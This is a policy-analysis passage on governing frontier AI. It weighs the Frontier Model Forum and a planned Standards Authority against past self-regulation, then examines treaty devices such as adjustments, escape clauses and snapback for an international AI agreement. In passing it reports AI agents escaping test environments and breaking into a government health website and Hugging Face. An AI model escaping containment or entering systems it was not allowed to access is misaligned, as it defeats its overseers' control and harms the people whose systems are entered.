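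A rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, makes it harder to credit the unions with all of this. A group of mostly North American brands set it up without unions as parties, and it claimed that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs, slightly more than the Accord's figure. Union-backed arbitration may therefore not have been essential for getting repairs done. But the Alliance closed in December 2018, at the end of its five-year term, while the Accord's unions, which had members in the factories, pressed for a new agreement each time the old one ran out.

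### What the Frontier Model Forum can and cannot do

The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that began work in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), named six members in testimony to Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. Under the agreement, members can voluntarily share information about flaws in models, such as prompts that get round safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks.

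In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not give the number of reports or an example of one company fixing a flaw after a warning from another. The full agreement is not public, and a comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* observes that outsiders therefore cannot tell how, or whether, anyone enforces it.

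If one member's staff notice that its agents keep escaping from their test environment, they may warn the other five companies, which can then check their own systems. But sharing is voluntary, and if the staff say nothing, no inspector will visit and find out. The Forum distinguishes this kind of exchange from incident reporting, in which a company has to inform an authority within a set time (*Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response frontier AI risks*). Like INPO, the Forum circulates lessons from accidents and near misses, but it has no inspections or ratings, and no regulator that can act on them.

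The Forum's membership looks different from that of Responsible Care. Its six members had the best scores for public disclosure in the study by Wang and colleagues, which is the opposite of what adverse selection would produce.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a stronger body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that they hope to launch one by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, who now work under terms negotiated separately with each firm. How it would enforce any of this is still unsettled. OpenAI has confirmed that the companies are working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

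| Body | Who inspects | Who sees the results | Sanction | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Each company assesses itself | The trade association | Expulsion, which it never used | None |
| INPO | INPO and staff from other operators | Members and their insurer; sometimes the regulator | Embarrassment, costlier insurance | A regulator that can close plants |
| Bangladesh Accord, 2013–2018 | Independent engineers | The public | Factories lose customers; brands face arbitration | Unions, and courts that enforce awards |
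| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Members see what others choose to share | None made public | None |
| Planned Standards Authority | Certified auditors, perhaps its own testers | Undecided | Undecided | None so far |

The Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members. By law, nearly every firm that trades for the public must belong, so expulsion puts a broker out of that business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. The Standards Authority would have none of this legal support, so a developer that disliked its rules could stay out or leave.

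The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that the new body could become a barrier to competitors, especially those that release their models openly.

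### Do AI developers share one another's losses?

Nuclear operators inspect one another because an accident at one plant can ruin them all. If an accident at one AI developer could do the same to the others, developers would have a reason to fund a strong industry body even if no law required it.

Some recent events suggest that one AI company's incident can affect the others. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, the government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety rules for every frontier AI company operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the planned duties, which include outside evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents. Public anger has also spread beyond the company responsible. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that anger over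 the Hugging Face break-in merged with existing hostility to data centres and AI companies in general.

However, it is hard to tell whether a firm is being blamed for its own conduct or for another firm's. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments. A regulator that investigates several of them may just be responding to what each has done. And California sued only OpenAI over the break-in.

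The main objection to comparing AI developers with nuclear utilities is that AI developers compete for customers. Most utilities were regional monopolies when the Three Mile Island reactor failed, so its customers could not switch to another supplier. A business that loses faith in one AI developer can buy from another the same day. A developer therefore loses from a rival's accident only if its share of the damage to the whole industry is larger than the business it wins.

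Suppose an accident leads to new rules that cost each of five developers $2 billion. If customers worth $4 billion leave the culprit and divide equally among the other four, each rival gains $1 billion but still ends up $1 billion worse off, so it has a reason to help prevent the accident. If customers worth $12 billion leave, each rival gains $3 billion and ends up $1 billion better off. New rules may not be a net cost to a leading company if they hurt newcomers more. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC had this in mind when he warned that AI companies' requests for exemption from competition law could look like "moat digging".

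Developers also have more to hide from one another than nuclear operators did. An AI researcher who saw how a rival trains its models could use that knowledge to take its customers, which an engineer could not do by learning how another nuclear plant maintains its pumps. Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, which would be the closest thing in AI to a peer inspection. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, on models that were already public. Such tests reveal few secrets because they don't cover how a company trains its models and uses them internally, which is where OpenAI's agents caused trouble.

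Members cooperate more easily against an outsider. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. All three lose if the copying succeeds, and sharing these methods doesn't require any of them to admit a failure of its own.

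Even a fully shared reputation might not be enough to make self-regulation work. Chemical companies' own polls showed that they shared one, but Responsible Care still did not make its members improve faster. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. They suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a member's conduct and do not compete with it.

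The small number of frontier developers helps. With six equal members instead of 180, a company that spends $10 million for a common benefit of $50 million gets back $8.3 million, almost enough to cover its spending. But this holds only if no member profits when another fails.

A legislature could bring AI developers closer to the position of nuclear operators by making them pay for one another's accidents. For example, each might have to contribute up to $500 million to a shared pool when an incident causes more damage than the responsible developer's insurance covers. Every developer would then have a reason to demand inspections of the others. Inspectors employed by the pool, with no ties to any one developer, could carry them out without revealing one company's secrets to another. A $500 million contribution might be too small, though, because a developer that stood to win $3 billion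 in new business from a rival's accident would still come out ahead.

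## Amending, suspending and leaving an agreement

If AI developers paid into a shared pool for accidents, a contribution large enough to deter carelessness this year might be too small next year. Most numbers in an AI agreement can become outdated in the same way. A party with no lawful way to adapt an outdated rule may break it or quietly stop following it. But provisions that let parties adapt an agreement can also help them avoid complying with it.

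### Six devices and the dangers they answer

| Device | How it works | Danger it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The parties change the text, and each state usually has to ratify the change (approve it through its own constitutional procedure) | The agreement leaves out something important |
| Adjustment | The parties change a number or date in an existing rule, without new ratification | A number goes out of date faster than legislatures can act |
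| Escape clause | A party suspends a duty temporarily under stated conditions | A short crisis makes compliance too costly |
| Fixed term | The agreement ends on a set date unless the parties renew it | The bargain turns out badly for one side |
| Withdrawal notice | A party that wants to leave announces it months ahead | A sudden exit gives the others no time to prepare |
| Snapback | Earlier penalties return automatically unless the parties agree to stop them | An ally of the offender blocks the punishment |

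States use some of these devices much more than others. In the random sample of economic, environmental, human rights and security agreements examined in Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement has a finite duration and a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* cites a study of 142 treaties in which 60% had a withdrawal clause, though fewer than half of the security agreements did. These clauses most often require six or twelve months' notice, and few require a state to justify withdrawing.

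### Trial periods for uncertain bargains

States may hesitate to sign an agreement if they cannot tell which of them will gain most from it. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, argues that they can solve this problem by signing for a limited term, watching the results and then renegotiating.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year to two states together. One will get 8 and the other 2, but neither knows which. If they sign for two years, one of them gets 2 in both years. If they sign for one year and then renegotiate, they can split the second year's gains equally.

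A state that dislikes risk will give up part of its share for this chance to correct the bargain. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of what it receives, an even chance of 8 or 2 is worth the same to it as a certain 4.5, which is 0.5 less than the average of 5. It would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to renegotiate. If the possible shares were 10 and 0, it would give up as much as 2.5. Greater uncertainty about the agreement makes a limited term more attractive.

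Noise, by which Koremenos means changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, has the opposite effect. A state whose economy does badly after it signs may be unable to tell whether the agreement or a recession is to blame, so it learns little from a trial period. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a later article, tested the argument on a random sample of agreements and found that states use finite terms more when uncertainty is greater.

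Koremenos's main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years and a review every five years. Some governments had feared that it would obstruct European integration, but experience showed that it did not. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

In the model, the parties' bargaining power does not change before they renegotiate. This assumption is doubtful for AI. A country that gains a large lead during the first term may demand a better deal in the renegotiation, and a rival that expects this has a reason to race while the agreement is still in force.

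### Exceptions that carry a cost

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies a different kind of uncertainty, in which a government that wants to keep an agreement may face a surge of pressure at home to break it. If any breach ends the agreement, one year of such pressure can undo decades of cooperation. An escape clause lets the government suspend its duty, accept a penalty and later return to the agreement.

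Whether an escape clause works depends on the size of its penalty. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 18 more to a party than a collapse, as in the repeated game with payoffs of 3 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The party would gain 2 by breaking the rule in a normal quarter and 25 in a rare crisis, and the other side notices every breach. Without an escape clause, the party complies in normal times but breaks the agreement for good in a crisis, because 25 is more than 18.

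With a penalty of 10, the party still complies in normal times. In a crisis it pays 10 out of its gain of 25, keeps the remaining 15 and preserves cooperation worth 18. If the penalty were only 1, the party would use the clause every quarter for a net gain of 2 each time. If it were 20, the party in a crisis would rather lose cooperation worth 18 than pay 20 to keep it.

Under world trade rules, a country that uses the main escape clause to protect an industry generally has to compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner point out that an institution only needs to confirm that the country paid the penalty, not collect it, because the country knows that the others will stop cooperating if it doesn't pay. They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments worry less about being stuck with a bad bargain.

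Their model assumes that each surge of pressure is independent of the last, so an escape clause suits a temporary crisis. If the temptation to cheat grows every quarter, as it may in AI, a party would soon need the exception permanently, and the parties would do better to renegotiate the rule.

### The objection that flexibility invites abuse

Helfer warns that states may use flexible provisions whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. An easy exit can also weaken an agreement before anyone leaves, because a state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to spend money on complying.

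In trade, governments can also raise tariffs without paying compensation by accusing foreign companies of dumping, or selling below a fair price. Rosendorff and Milner report that countries had used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. Under the costlier American escape clause, industries brought 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, and only 13 industries won protection. The two figures cover different countries and periods, but they fit the prediction that states use a cheap exception much more often.

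Helfer adds that if leaving is too hard, states may refuse to sign, or may break the treaty when it becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Drafters therefore have to make leaving hard enough that states don't do it casually, but still more attractive than openly breaking the treaty. Many investment treaties, for example, protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends, so a government can leave but cannot immediately escape its old duties.

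### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, a group of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by about 1999. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

The parties could act this quickly because the protocol allows adjustments, which tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. Expert panels assess the science, environmental effects and available technology at least every four years, and the parties can then adjust the limits. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries present. Six months after formal notification, the change binds every party, including those that voted against it.

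Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add HFCs, a group of coolants that warm the climate. The United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022.

Poorer countries had an extra ten years to meet the original limits. Richer countries have contributed more than $4 billion to a fund that paid the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. The protocol also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with states that stayed outside. A country that refused to join would therefore lose both the money and its suppliers, and every state eventually joined.

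In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

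China increased its inspections and acted against illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply, and those from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level. The other parties achieved this through evidence and repeated questions, without sanctions, much as the managerial school would recommend.

Conditions were favourable, however. The culprits appear to have been small companies, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them. Unlike a secret training run, CFC-11 also leaves a trace that any country can measure, because it spreads through the whole atmosphere, yet detection still took about five years.

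### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iraq was a member, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, where they checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not entered.

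The inspectors had checked whether any declared material was missing, as the rules required, but the rules gave them little chance to look for anything undeclared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and the factories that make parts for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and can take samples that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material.

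This repair took six years and binds only the states that accept it. More than 140 have done so. Iran signed its protocol in 2003, applied it for some years without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021. A state with something to hide can refuse an improvement that is optional.

North Korea exposed a flaw in the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. When it decided to leave in January 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The drafters could have prevented this argument by stating that a suspended notice period must start again.

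### New START and an improvised suspension

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The quota limited the burden on the host, and because the visiting side chose the site at short notice, the host had to keep all its declarations accurate.

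The United States and Russia paused inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty but would still respect its limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld some of its own data in response.

New START allowed a party to withdraw with three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia suspended its participation anyway, in effect giving itself an escape clause with no conditions, penalty or return date. A written escape clause might not have changed Russia's decision, but it could have specified Russia's obligations during the suspension.

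New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. It expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). A fixed term helps parties only if they are willing to negotiate when it ends, and even willing parties can start too late to avoid a gap. New START's predecessor expired in December 2009, while talks were still under way, and inspectors had no treaty right to visit for the next 14 months.

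### The Iran deal and its snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and had to accept extensive inspections. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018, arguing that the deal was too weak and too short, and restored American sanctions.

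Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them in steps. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month.

The deal's snapback was designed to get around the veto in the UN Security Council. The council normally needs a resolution to impose sanctions, and Russia or China could block it. Under the deal, a participant could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its obligations. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

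The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before it was due to expire, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the snapback restored the sanctions in law but did not ensure that every country would apply them.

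Iran faced the automatic return of sanctions if it broke the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving while Iran complied.

### Which failures better inspections would have prevented

| Case | What the other parties knew | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Nothing for about five years | Speed of detection |
| Iraq before 1991 | That its declared material was in order | Scope of inspection |
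| New START from 2022 | That Russia was refusing inspections | Political will |
| Iran deal in 2018 | That Iran was keeping to the limits | Political will |
| Iran deal from 2021 | Less each year, as Iran reduced access | Political will, then verification |

Better inspections would have helped in the first two cases, but they would not have saved New START or kept the United States in the Iran deal. In both of those, the loss of political will damaged verification, because a party that no longer wants an agreement stops admitting inspectors.

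Parties that still wanted an agreement were able to repair its verification, although in Iraq's case the problem came to light only through a war. Four regimes are too few to establish a rule, and poor verification can itself weaken political will, because a government that cannot check its rival finds it harder to defend the agreement at home. Still, the cases suggest that drafters should not expect better monitoring to keep a reluctant party in an agreement.

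### When the regulated technology changes within months

Nuclear weapons developed over decades, but Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that AI may advance significantly during negotiations. An AI agreement therefore needs a faster process like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full agreement that includes such a procedure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, governs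 a technical body that does the daily work.

The draft lets thresholds change more quickly than the main text. The technical body, which tests models trained within the limits, can propose new thresholds at any time. If delay would endanger security, its director can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Every council member must agree to any change in the main text. All parties meet every three years to review the agreement.

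This speed matters because, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the unchanged limit could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computation when the parties signed. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues accept that three years between review conferences may be too long.

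The council's decision rule is a more serious weakness. Requiring consensus does protect the agreement from pressure to relax it, as its proponents argue, but it also makes the agreement hard to tighten. Suppose the technical body discovers that models just under the limit have become dangerous and cuts the limit by half. If either the United States or China refuses to approve the cut, the old limit returns after 30 days.

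Inspections of suspicious sites also need the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

The agreement could apply the logic of the snapback to this problem by lowering the training limit automatically on fixed dates unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged. Either government could then veto keeping the higher limit. If progress turned out slower than expected, both would have a reason to cancel the next cut.

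Countries outside the council have less protection than parties to the Montreal Protocol. They can propose amendments but can't vote on them, and an amendment takes effect when the council agrees. A country that objects can only leave and give up its large AI clusters. The draft offers members access to chips that it denies to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties. Some governments may still refuse to sign an agreement that two other countries can amend without their consent.

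### Leaving, suspending and restoring penalties in AI

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and that a five-year pause might not be enough. A party may withdraw on the usual ground of supreme interests, with 12 months' notice. During those months it must remove or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it works towards superintelligence after leaving, the remaining parties may still act against it, with military force as a last resort.

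Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go well beyond earlier treaties. There is a sound reason for them, since a country that left with its chips could resume training at once. But a government that believes its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to hand over its most valuable technology before leaving. The threat of force might persuade a small country, but it is much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and whose departure would matter most.

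Scher and colleagues suggest stronger versions, such as placing important data centres in third countries, where others could seize them if the owner withdrew. This would also make a snapback more useful. If the United States had sold chips to China in return for China joining the agreement, it could stop new sales but could not recover the chips already delivered. It could much more easily cut off China's access to a data centre in a third country.

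The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology but has no general escape clause. That is probably right for the training limit, because suspending it can't always be reversed the way a temporary tariff increase can. Even if the suspension lasted only a few months, a country could train a dangerous model in that time and keep it.

An escape clause would suit duties that a party can suspend and later resume without lasting harm. For example, a pandemic or a military emergency might force a country to close a data centre to inspectors. The clause could allow this for 60 days if the country switched off the chips and let sensors confirm it. Losing the use of the chips would be the burden that Rosendorff and Milner recommend placing on a party that uses an escape clause, and it would prevent the country from using the closure to hide a training run.

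### A timetable for five years

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training for five years, the length of the pause in Plan A. The timetable below starts when the agreement takes effect and uses the draft's thresholds.

| Date | What happens | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | The technical body tests the strongest permitted models and reports to both governments | Two reports before each decision help separate a trend from one odd result |
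| Every 6 months | The training limits fall by 42% unless both governments agree to keep them | This offsets algorithmic progress at a factor of three per year |
| At any time | The technical body can tighten a limit until the next six-monthly decision, unless both governments cancel the change | A jump in algorithms may come between scheduled dates |
| Month 12 | The parties review the cost of monitoring and the record of false alarms | In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months |
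| Month 24 | The parties decide which new verification devices to adopt | One promising design may take up to two years to develop and test |
| Month 30 | The main review decides whether the agreement still works and opens talks on renewal | Without slower algorithmic progress, the threshold for monitoring clusters would by then have to fall to a single chip |
| Month 48 | The agreement renews for another five years unless a party gives notice | A party that leaves then has 12 months to wind down under inspection |

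The review in month 24 relies on Scher and Thiergart's estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure processor for monitoring AI chips in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. If the device is late, the parties should keep their inspectors in place and set a new date rather than accept a device that nobody has tested properly.

The main review comes in month 30 because automatic cuts to the monitoring threshold cannot keep up with algorithmic progress indefinitely. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the draft's threshold of 16 H100 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and one after two and a half. Inspectors would then have to monitor every powerful computer in private hands, which they could not do. By month 30 the parties would need evidence that limits on research had slowed progress, or they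 would have to replace the agreement's central rule.

If renewal talks start at the same review, the parties have another 30 months before the term ends. Even with decades of experience with such treaties, the United States and Russia needed about 22 months to bring New START into force after announcing talks.

If an agreement renews by default, the parties would expect it to continue unless one of them gave notice, so they would be less tempted to cheat than if they knew when it would end. Notice given in month 48 would still create a dangerous final year. Inspections and the limits on training should therefore continue until the last day, and each side should keep some benefit, such as access to data centres abroad, that it would lose at once if it cheated.
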